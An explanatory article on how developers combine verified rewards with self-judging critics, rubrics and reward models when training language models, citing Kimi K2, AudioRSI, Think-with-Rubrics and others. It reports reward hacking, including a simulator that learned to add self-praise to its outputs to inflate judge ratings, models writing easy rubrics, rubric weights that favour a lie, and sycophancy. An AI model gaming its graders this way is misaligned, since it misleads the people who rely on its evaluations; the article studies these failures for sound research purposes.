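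A small test can show a drop in refusals even when the model's behavior hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own mathematics solutions and saw an apparent 10-point drop in refusals because their test was too small. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after training, two independent tests of 50 requests each will show a drop of at least 10 points about one time in ten. With 1,000 requests in each test, a drop that large would almost never occur by chance.

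## How do developers combine outside and self-generated feedback?

In recent training recipes, developers tend to choose the source of feedback by task. They use programs and answer keys to score whatever can be checked that way, and a language model with a rubric to score the rest. They differ on whether that language model should be the same model that is being trained.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

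In July 2025 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes self-judging at a much larger scale than the research experiments, whose models had at most 72 billion parameters.

For mathematics, logic and programming, K2 learned from known answers and unit tests. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, it judged its own responses:

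1. During supervised fine-tuning, the team taught K2 to judge as well as to answer, using public and in-house preference datasets.
2. K2 wrote several responses to each general prompt.
3. In the role of critic, K2 compared the responses two at a time against a set of rubrics and ranked them.
4. Reinforcement learning made responses with above-average rewards more likely.
5. Meanwhile, the critic kept training on K2's latest responses to tasks with checkable answers, so that real outcomes could correct its judgement.

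The critic here is a judge, unlike the critic in PPO.

The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. They don't cover whether the response is true, so the team trained another judge to find sentences that make unsupported factual claims. Prescriptive rubrics forbid opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good, and annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. K2 can weigh any rubric that isn't mandatory against its own "internal priors", so nobody can read the part of the standard that stays in the model's weights.

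The rules also penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer. The team warns that K2 may therefore overstate its certainty.

Each update minimises the average over responses of

[ r(y) − average r − τ × log( policy(y) / previous policy(y) ) ]²

The loss is zero when each response's log-ratio equals the difference between its reward and the average reward, divided by τ. This is the closed-form optimum of RLHF, with τ in place of β and the average reward in place of β × log Z. Suppose four responses win all, two thirds, one third and none of their comparisons, and those shares serve as rewards. With τ at 0.5, the target makes the best response 2.7 times as likely as under the previous policy and the worst 0.37 times as likely. Because the formula measures change from the previous policy, it limits each step but not the total drift from the starting model. The team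 added a loss on hand-picked examples to keep K2 from forgetting what it had learned.

On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 user votes. It also won 85.0% of creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges, against 72.8% for the next best model tested. *Kimi K2* reports no run without the self-critique and none with a frozen critic, so the results don't show how much self-critique or updating the critic contributed.

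### Does it help to keep the critic up to date?

*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design in a smaller experiment, training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and a copy of the model compared them in pairs. Each response earned the share of its comparisons that it won, plus 1 point for a correct answer and a small reward for correct formatting. A wrong answer that won every comparison could therefore score the same as a right answer that lost every one, if both earned the same formatting reward.

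At regular intervals, the current policy replaced the critic, unless its accuracy on a batch of training questions had fallen behind the critic's.

| Reward | Accuracy on MMAU test-mini |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 74.6% |
| Correct answers and a frozen outside judge | 75.1% |
| Correct answers and self-critique, critic replaced every 50 steps | 74.6% |
| The same, every 200 steps | 76.1% |
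| The same, every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| The same, every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |

The test has 1,000 questions, so the best setting got 15 more right than training on correct answers alone. The team ran each setting once, so that gain could be noise, and they also compared the intervals on this same test. The other three benchmarks are better evidence because the team used only the 200-step setting on them. Self-critique gained 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points on those benchmarks.

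The result supports refreshing the critic. But every training question had a known answer, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that matters most for K2, that learning from checkable tasks improves a model's judgement of essays and advice.

Later Kimi reports keep the division between checked and judged tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes using rule-based rewards where rules can check the outcome, and *generative reward models*, language models that write out an evaluation, for general tasks. The team also used these models in addition to verified rewards for coding and search agents, with several alternative rubrics to make any one of them harder to exploit. The report presents this as an extension of K2's self-critique, but its account of the reward models doesn't specify whether they are copies of the policy or whether training updates them. Kimi's July 2026 announcement of K3 left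 the training details to a separate technical report.

### Recipes without self-judging

The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through an offline DPO stage. Qwen models, which Alibaba develops, wrote both responses in each pair. The team paired responses from a stronger and a weaker model and labelled the stronger model's response as preferred, a heuristic called *delta learning*. A language model judged part of the data for the Instruct version. The other pairs did not require comparing the responses.

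A preference label based on which model wrote each response can be wrong for a given pair, but such errors may matter less than expected. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematical solutions from a smaller model. The trained model scored 57.3% when the preferred solutions were right and the rejected ones wrong, and 56.6% with the labels reversed. Correctness therefore contributed little in this test, but because the same model wrote both solutions in each pair, the test did not measure the effect of a gap in ability between models.

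If the same two writers produce every pair, the policy can also learn to recognise the stronger writer's habits instead of better answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) drew each pair's writers at random from groups of models to make this shortcut harder to learn.

Other recipes train a separate generative reward model. An ordinary preference label records which response won, so a reward model can pick the right response for a bad reason. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses human-written critiques. Qwen3.7-Max turned the points in those critiques into rubrics, and another model, the Meta-Critic, learned to reward critiques that meet such criteria. The criteria can then guide training on data that has only preference labels. The finished reward model works without the Meta-Critic. It did better on seven reward model benchmarks and improved the policies trained with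 it.

Closed laboratories publish less about their training. Anthropic, for example, has published its 2022 Constitutional AI method and the constitution for its current Claude models. The constitution describes how the models are meant to behave, but not which model compares the responses, how often that model changes or how much its judgments count relative to other rewards.

### Rubrics as a middle course

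With a rubric, one party can write the criteria and another can apply them. People can write criteria for a self-judging policy to apply, as the physicians did for HealthBench, or the policy can write criteria for an outside model to apply. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores a response by the weighted share of criteria it meets, giving hard rules twice the weight of general principles.

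Suppose the rubric for the email to the professor has two hard rules worth two points each (name the assignment and propose a new date) and three principles worth one point each (be polite, be brief and be honest). An email that invents an illness but meets every other criterion scores 6/7, or 0.86. An honest email that omits only the new date scores 5/7, or 0.71, so training favours the lie. Making honesty a hard rule only ties the two emails at 6/8. If a criterion should never be traded away, failing it should disqualify the response, or the criterion should carry a much larger weight.

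### When the model writes its own criteria

Yu and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a rubric and then an answer. A separately trained verifier checked the answer against the model's rubric, the dataset's rubric, or both. The reward depended mainly on this check and to a lesser extent on the format. The table shows the average score on three instruction-following tests, and how accurately another model judged responses on RewardBench 2 when it used the trained model's rubrics.

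| Training | Following instructions | Judging with its rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.2 | 71.7% |
| Dataset's rubrics only | 56.8 | 74.6% |
| Own rubrics only | 57.2 | 68.1% |
| Both | 57.9 | 73.6% |

With only its own rubrics, the model followed instructions about as well as with the dataset's, but its rubrics became less useful for judging. It had learned to meet its own criteria, which helps on tasks with explicit instructions. On EvalAgent, where experts' criteria are mostly implicit in the request, the model scored 43.0% with its own rubrics, 47.8% with the dataset's and 50.1% with both. It also had outside help throughout, since it learned the format from Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter model trained the verifier.

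A model that writes its own grading criteria can make them easy to meet. Yu and colleagues discouraged this with a reward for the number of criteria, which was highest at ten and fell to zero at five or fifteen. Without this reward, the average number of criteria on EvalAgent dropped from 8.3 to 4.5, and the score dropped from 50.1% to 45.6%. The remaining criteria tended to merge several requirements into one. The reward prevents this drop in number, but it would be the same for ten trivial criteria as for ten useful ones.

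Developers can also improve self-written rubrics by giving the model information it doesn't already have. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model search for facts and common mistakes before it wrote criteria for each task. After one round of training on its own rubrics, the model did better at expert reasoning but worse at research tasks. Two more rounds largely corrected this imbalance, and the model then did better at expert reasoning than a version trained on GPT-5's rubrics. That comparison gives the self-written rubrics an advantage, because the model had three rounds of reinforcement learning with them and only one with GPT-5's.

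### Self-praise and a rule-based check

Models can also exploit criteria that developers set. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates computer environments, such as by predicting what a terminal will print after a command. A language model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its ratings without making the simulation more accurate.

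In response, the Qwen team gave the judge only the prediction, without the policy's reasoning. It also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the output is fully determined, so that praise would not raise the score in those cases. For part of the data, a program checked the prediction and returned a pass or fail.

The average rating, multiplied by five, gives a score between 5 and 25. The program gives 0 or 25, and the team combined the two scores at nine to one. If those are weights, with the larger one on the rating, failing the program's check lowers the combined score by 2.5 points, while a model inflating its own average rating from 4 to 4.5 raises it by 2.25. The check can therefore offset a little over half a point of inflation in the average rating, and only where a program exists.

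Training with this combination was stable. By contrast, training barely progressed when a judge had to decide whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, because the judge rejected too many accurate predictions. The team had also changed the judge's instructions and inputs, so it is unclear how much the rule-based check contributed to the stability.

### What each arrangement costs

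AI labels are far cheaper than human ones, but online training can need a large number of them. Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 judge calls, or twice that to judge each pair in both orders, while scoring each response separately takes only n.

| Arrangement | Outside labels | New responses per prompt | Judge calls per prompt | Models in memory during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
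| Offline DPO | Stored pairs | None | None | Policy and reference model |
| RLHF with PPO | Pairs for the reward model | At least 1 | 1 short pass per response | Policy, reference model, reward model and value-estimating critic |
| Self-rewarding rounds, as in Yuan and colleagues | Seed answers and rankings | 4 | 12 | Policy and reference model |
| Self-critique in pairs, as in Fan and colleagues | Known answers | 8 | 28, or 56 in both orders | Policy, reference model and judging copy |
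| Self-written and dataset rubrics, as in Yu and colleagues | Rubrics and data for the verifier | 8 | 16 | Policy and verifier |

The calls also differ in how much computation they need. A generative judge may write hundreds of tokens before its verdict, while an ordinary reward model writes none. Yu and colleagues' verifier checks a whole rubric in one pass. Mei and colleagues' judge checks each criterion separately, so four responses and ten criteria take 40 judgements. Their method needed only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples, against 16,000 to 90,000 for the systems they compared it with, but those figures don't include the searches used to produce each rubric.

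Memory matters most for the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, an extra copy of Kimi K2 takes about two terabytes, which requires 26 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas an 8-billion-parameter verifier takes 16 gigabytes. A policy that judges with its current weights needs no extra copy, but its standards change with every update.

### Matching the feedback to the task

The choices below are based on results from different models and benchmarks. The evidence is weakest for safety-critical behavior, where no experiment here compares the main options directly.

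| Condition | Source of responses | Judge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | The current policy, refreshed at intervals | A program or answer key | Lanchantin and colleagues got nearly all the benefit of online training this way. In Zhou's audit, self-judging raised the pass rate but not accuracy. |
| Open-ended tasks | The current policy | A model applying criteria from experts, with occasional checks by judges who don't see the criteria | Ye and colleagues' model improved by grading itself on physicians' criteria. Judges without the rubric preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' original model to the trained one. |
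| Few labels | The current policy | A stronger, frozen model, calibrated on the available labels | Lee and colleagues got similar results from AI and human labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated a judge with 1,024 labelled answers. |
| Weak starting model | Stored responses from other models, then its own | An outside model | This order worked best for Zephyr in Sun and colleagues' tests. Zhu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model became much less safe when it judged itself. |
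| Safety-critical conduct | The current policy, on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour | A separate model with specific written criteria, whose verdicts people check | Bai and colleagues' AI feedback reduced harm. Gemma favoured sycophancy even with a constitution that forbids it, as Gaebler and colleagues found. |
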